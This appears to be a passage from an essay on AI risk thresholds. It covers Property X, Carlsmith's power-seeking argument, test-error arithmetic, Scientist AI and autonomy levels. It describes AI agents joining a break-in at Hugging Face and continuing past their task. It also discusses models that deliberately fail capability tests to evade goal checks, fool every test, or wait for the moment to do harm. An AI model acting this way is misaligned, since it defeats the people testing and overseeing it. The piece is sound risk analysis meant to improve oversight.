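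Propensity and unreliability determine how often a system acts harmfully, while capability and affordances determine whether it succeeds. The table compares four invented systems, with the severity of the possible disaster set at 1 for each.

| System | Chance it acts harmfully | Chance it succeeds | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able but passive | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Erratic | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
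| Weak, with a harmful goal | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| Able, with a harmful goal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The able system with a harmful goal is 5,000 times as dangerous as any of the others, although it is no more capable than the passive one and no more inclined to do harm than the weak one.

People can also direct a system to do harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody tries this, and that the system obeys. The passive system adds 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, a hundred times the harm it would do by itself, while the weak one adds 0.000001. Capability therefore matters even in a system with no goals of its own.

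The formula also assumes that a system is equally likely to act harmfully whether it has a good chance of success or none. A patient system would wait for a good chance. Suppose that 10 situations in 1,000 offer a 90% chance of success and the rest offer none. A system that acts harmfully in ten situations picked at random will succeed 0.09 times on average, while one that waits for the ten good ones will succeed nine times. Testers would record the same rate of harmful acts for both systems (1%) and the same average chance of success across all situations (0.9%), yet the patient system does 100 times as much harm. This is a reason to look at whether a system can plan and understand its situation, as well as how often it misbehaves.

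### Property X

In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) use "Property X" to mean a group of characteristics that they consider intrinsically dangerous in advanced AI. These include agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness (an understanding of power and of how to influence events). The researchers plot Property X against capability and place the danger where both are high.

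Matteucci and colleagues compare this to electricity and climate change. A country's emissions depend on how much power it generates and how dirty its power stations are, so it can use less electricity, switch to cleaner sources or capture the carbon. With AI, people can limit capability, limit Property X or learn to align systems that have both. Matteucci and colleagues concentrate on limiting Property X because they think AI can provide most of its benefits with little Property X.

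They rated seven systems themselves. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, got "none/low", as did facial recognition and Tesla's self-driving software. A simulated worm got "low", ChatGPT "low/medium", and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, "medium". Only Gato, a DeepMind model that could play video games and control a robot arm, got "high". They expected other experts to agree closely but didn't test this, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet defined the property well enough to measure it directly.

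The ratings quickly became outdated. ChatGPT scored low partly because it had "no agency, no strategic planning". Three years later, OpenAI's language models worked as agents for long periods, and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. It also now seems odd to rank Gato above ChatGPT, since Gato was a small model that had mostly learned to copy demonstrations. Matteucci and colleagues did warn that research might soon produce systems high in both capability and Property X.

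Better models explain only part of the change. A developer can use the same language model to answer a single question, or run it in a loop with tools, memory and a long task. A rating therefore has to cover the whole set-up, and testers must revise it whenever somebody connects a new tool.

The two scales also overlap, because planning and strategic awareness are capabilities. A high score for Property X is evidence that a system could pursue a goal effectively, but not that the goal is bad, so an excellent and completely loyal assistant would score about as high as a treacherous one.

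Testing for Property X would be intrusive and expensive, so Matteucci and colleagues would test only systems that already look highly capable. A regulator could identify these systems by their training compute, number of weights, amount of data and lack of human supervision. It would then score them for Property X, and developers of high-scoring systems would have to run further tests and keep audit logs before continuing.

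### Carlsmith's six conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built a full argument for catastrophe on a similar combination of properties. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers systems with three features:

- **Advanced capability:** they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** they make and carry out plans to reach objectives, using a model of the world.
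- **Strategic awareness:** their model of the world is good enough to show what they would gain from having power over people.

He focuses on systems that seek power because they might resist correction. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. If a system causes harm without seeking power, people have a better chance of noticing and stopping it before the damage becomes enormous.

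Carlsmith then lists six conditions that would together lead to an existential catastrophe, roughly an event that destroys most of the value of humanity's future. He estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

| Condition, by 2070 | Probability | Probability of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
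| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He calls the numbers unstable. His low and high estimates for the conditions gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%. The first two conditions look more likely now that companies sell agents widely and some models outperform experts at important tasks. If we treat both as certain and keep his estimates for the other conditions, the total is about 10%.

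Thorstad doubts that training mistakes would make systems seek power on this scale. A system that cared slightly too much about green tea would be misaligned, but that wouldn't make it overthrow governments. Carlsmith's argument needs systems that hardly mind disempowering humanity, or that want something else so much that they would do it anyway. Thorstad finds no example of training going that badly wrong. Many of the known training mistakes involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests it was supposed to open.

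He also told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, and it gave sensible moral reasons.

That is weak evidence of how a model would act, because agents in the Hugging Face break-in often continued after recognising that the attack was outside their task. But cheating on a test is far smaller in scale than seeking power over humanity, so Thorstad's point about scale still holds.

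In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (2021) argues that Carlsmith's figure is far too low. He uses a three-step version of the argument and gives the steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He suspects that Carlsmith's estimate is low largely because it splits the argument into so many steps. Someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain may put each step near 50%, which gives 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the subject.

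Multiplying the probabilities also gives the wrong answer if people forget that the conditions tend to hold or fail together. Suppose alignment is equally likely to turn out hard or easy. If it is hard, each of two bad events has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each event then has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of both is 41%, not the 25% that comes from multiplying 50% by 50%. Once the first has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the second has an 82% chance. Carlsmith's method accounts for this only if he raises the later probabilities enough.

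Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need many conditions, such as the claim that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. It takes skill to divide an argument where its parts are separate, and he thinks his own needs at least three steps.

In 2023, a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, assessed the six conditions and put the overall probability at 1%. Informed estimates range from 1% to 77%, so nobody could use this argument to set a risk threshold. It is more useful as a guide to what testers should look for. Carlsmith has not heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists.

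### Any property, all of them, or capability first

The forum article *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's argument, in which all six conditions must hold, with a later one by Soares, in which any of several conditions is enough. People who design a threshold can similarly require all of the properties or any one of them, but they also have to allow for mistakes in the tests.

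Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, let any one property decide. They propose three tiers of access to AI, from learning tools that anyone may download to frontier systems reserved for vetted organisations. A regulator would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings sets the tier:

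tier = max(capability, autonomy, stakes, purpose and safety)

A moderately capable agent with wide powers to act alone would therefore go into the top tier. That seems reasonable for deciding who may use a system, since a mistake only means extra paperwork for some users. It would be a poor way to decide which systems to stop because, of the four invented systems, it would stop the erratic one and the weak one, which are close to harmless.

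Requiring a system to be capable, unpredictable and in pursuit of a harmful goal has the opposite fault, because the rule would stop none of the four systems. Even the worst of them would pass if it pursued its goal steadily, since its behaviour would then be predictable. Dropping unpredictability from the rule would stop that system, but the capable, passive one would still pass, and a criminal could use it.

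Errors in the tests add to these faults. Suppose that of 1,000 models, 100 are capable of serious harm, 100 have a harmful goal, and only 10 are in both groups. There is one test for the capability and another for the goal. Each test flags 90% of the models that have the property and 10% of those that don't, and the two tests' errors are independent.

| Rule for stopping a model | Stopped, of the 10 with both | Stopped, of the other 990 |
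|---|---|---|
| It fails the capability test | 9 | 171 |
| It fails either test | 9.9 | 318 |
| It fails both tests | 8.1 | 24 |
| It fails the capability test, then a more sensitive goal test | 8.9 | 58 |

Stopping every model that fails either test catches almost all of the ten dangerous models, but it nearly doubles the number of other models stopped. Stopping only the models that fail both tests removes most of the false alarms but misses about two of the ten.

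Testing for capability first and then giving the same goal test only to the models it flags would stop the same models as requiring both. Only 180 models would need the second test instead of 1,000, so the testers could search those more thoroughly for harmful goals. The last row shows the results if the goal test detects 99% of harmful goals but gives false alarms 30% of the time. The two-step procedure then catches nearly as many of the ten as the capability test alone and stops about a third as many other models.

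Capability alone should still trigger safeguards against misuse, such as filters and vetting, while signs of a harmful goal should be a reason to stop the model. The rule that requires both would leave about 82 capable models with no harmful goal unrestricted. If people could do 0.005 units of harm with each, as with the invented passive system, the total would be 0.41 units. The two or so dangerous models that the tests missed would do about 0.48 units. A rule that ignored misuse would therefore leave almost half of the remaining harm unaddressed.

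Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's rules on sabotage already work partly in this way, since they look at ability first and propensity later.

All of this depends on the capability test. A model that deliberately does badly on it would pass, and nobody would then look at the model's goals. Testers could reduce this risk by giving the goal test to a random sample of the models that passed. Matteucci and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose few inspectors can't check every fuel rod, so they check random samples. A 5% sample would add only 41 tests in the example, but it would catch about one in twenty of the models that had passed by deliberately doing badly.

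Extra tests also help less if a model can fool all of them. Suppose every dangerous model that passes one test also passes the other. Stopping models that fail either test would then catch only 9 of the 10 dangerous models, the same as a single test, and could still stop as many as 318 models that aren't dangerous.

For a model with downloadable weights, a good result on the goal test means little, because anyone can retrain the model. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. The decision to release a model's weights should therefore depend on capability alone.

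In this scheme, unpredictability is a reason for wider safety margins. Suppose testers think a model's chance of success at some attack is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1. The formula should use the average, about 0.05, which is 50 times the lower estimate. A company that understands its model poorly should therefore treat it as more dangerous until it has better evidence. If further tests show that 0.001 is right, the company can relax the safeguards.

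### Capable AI without agency

Because the factors in the formula multiply, another option is to keep a system's capability and remove its tendency to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

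The proposed system could help human scientists, help researchers design safer superintelligent AI, or check the actions of ordinary agents. To check an agent's planned action, it would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if that chance were above a set limit.

Even a system that only answers questions could influence events. If it predicted that a candidate would lose an election, some of her supporters might stay at home and make the prediction come true. A system that learned to make its predictions come true would have begun to act on the world. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its effects on the world. They would also ask it to predict what would happen if it didn't exist.

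The researchers who proposed the Scientist AI expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training problem has a single correct solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. If they are right, capability would no longer be a warning sign that this kind of system might do harm of its own accord. But the proposal is a research plan, and developers would have to show that a trained system had no hidden goals, which again means looking for goals nobody has named.

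Misuse would remain a problem too. Like the invented passive system, a Scientist AI that understood biology better than any human could be very useful to a terrorist. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy could withhold answers with harmful effects. Capability would trigger this safeguard, as it triggers the ones that companies use now.

### Does useful work need agency?

The main objection, from Carlsmith, is that much of what people want from AI seems to need planning. Selling a product or running an experiment requires predicting what different actions would lead to and choosing the one that works best. Even a system that only makes predictions may do better if it plans which data to gather and which lines of thought to follow. Planning could also develop in such a system without anyone intending it.

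Soares goes further, arguing that an AI able to design a complicated, working machine must already be focusing its thinking on consequences, which he would call planning. He thinks it makes little difference whether the AI builds the machine itself or hands people the drawings.

Carlsmith is less sure, because he thinks people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. They might once have expected that writing complex code would require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that could write it planned at all. He would find it very reassuring if systems without agency turned out to be just as useful.

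Matteucci and colleagues expect such systems to do well at drug discovery, medical diagnosis and engineering. They think limits on Property X would hurt most in long-term strategy, military operations and autonomous scientific discovery. Bengio and colleagues are more optimistic about science, because they think a system could use its probabilities to identify the most informative experiment for people to carry out. This would be slower than letting an agent run the laboratory. A company that accepted the delay might lose business to one that didn't, so voluntary restraint may not last.

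People can also build an agent out of passive parts. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's planning with separate systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of them is trying to make money, but together they behave like an agent that is. A regulator who tested each system alone would find no agent to restrict.

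The owner of a capable question-answering system could make it act by putting it in a loop, asking it what to do next and letting a simple program carry out each answer. This weakens any rule that exempts a model because it is passive. Testers would have to examine the products people build from a model as well as the model itself.

A Scientist AI that checks an agent's actions is also part of a larger system that acts. Suppose the checker misses 1% of harmful plans, and the agent submits 100 versions of one. If the misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets through. The operator would have to stop the agent after the first serious refusal.

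A limit on autonomy may be easier to enforce than a ban on agency, because it restricts what people let a system do. Toh and Jain describe five levels:

| Level | What the system may do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Answer direct prompts |
| 1 | Use tools within a single turn, with human confirmation |
| 2 | Carry out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints |
| 3 | Work for long periods with authority to act outside |
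| 4 | Acquire resources, start other agents or change its own set-up |

A company could keep its most capable models at level 2 until they passed demanding tests for harmful goals. Inspectors could check the permissions without knowing the models' motives. The checkpoints would slow the work, and busy staff might approve plans without reading them. The permissions would also have to work in practice, unlike the separation between agents in OpenAI's July test.
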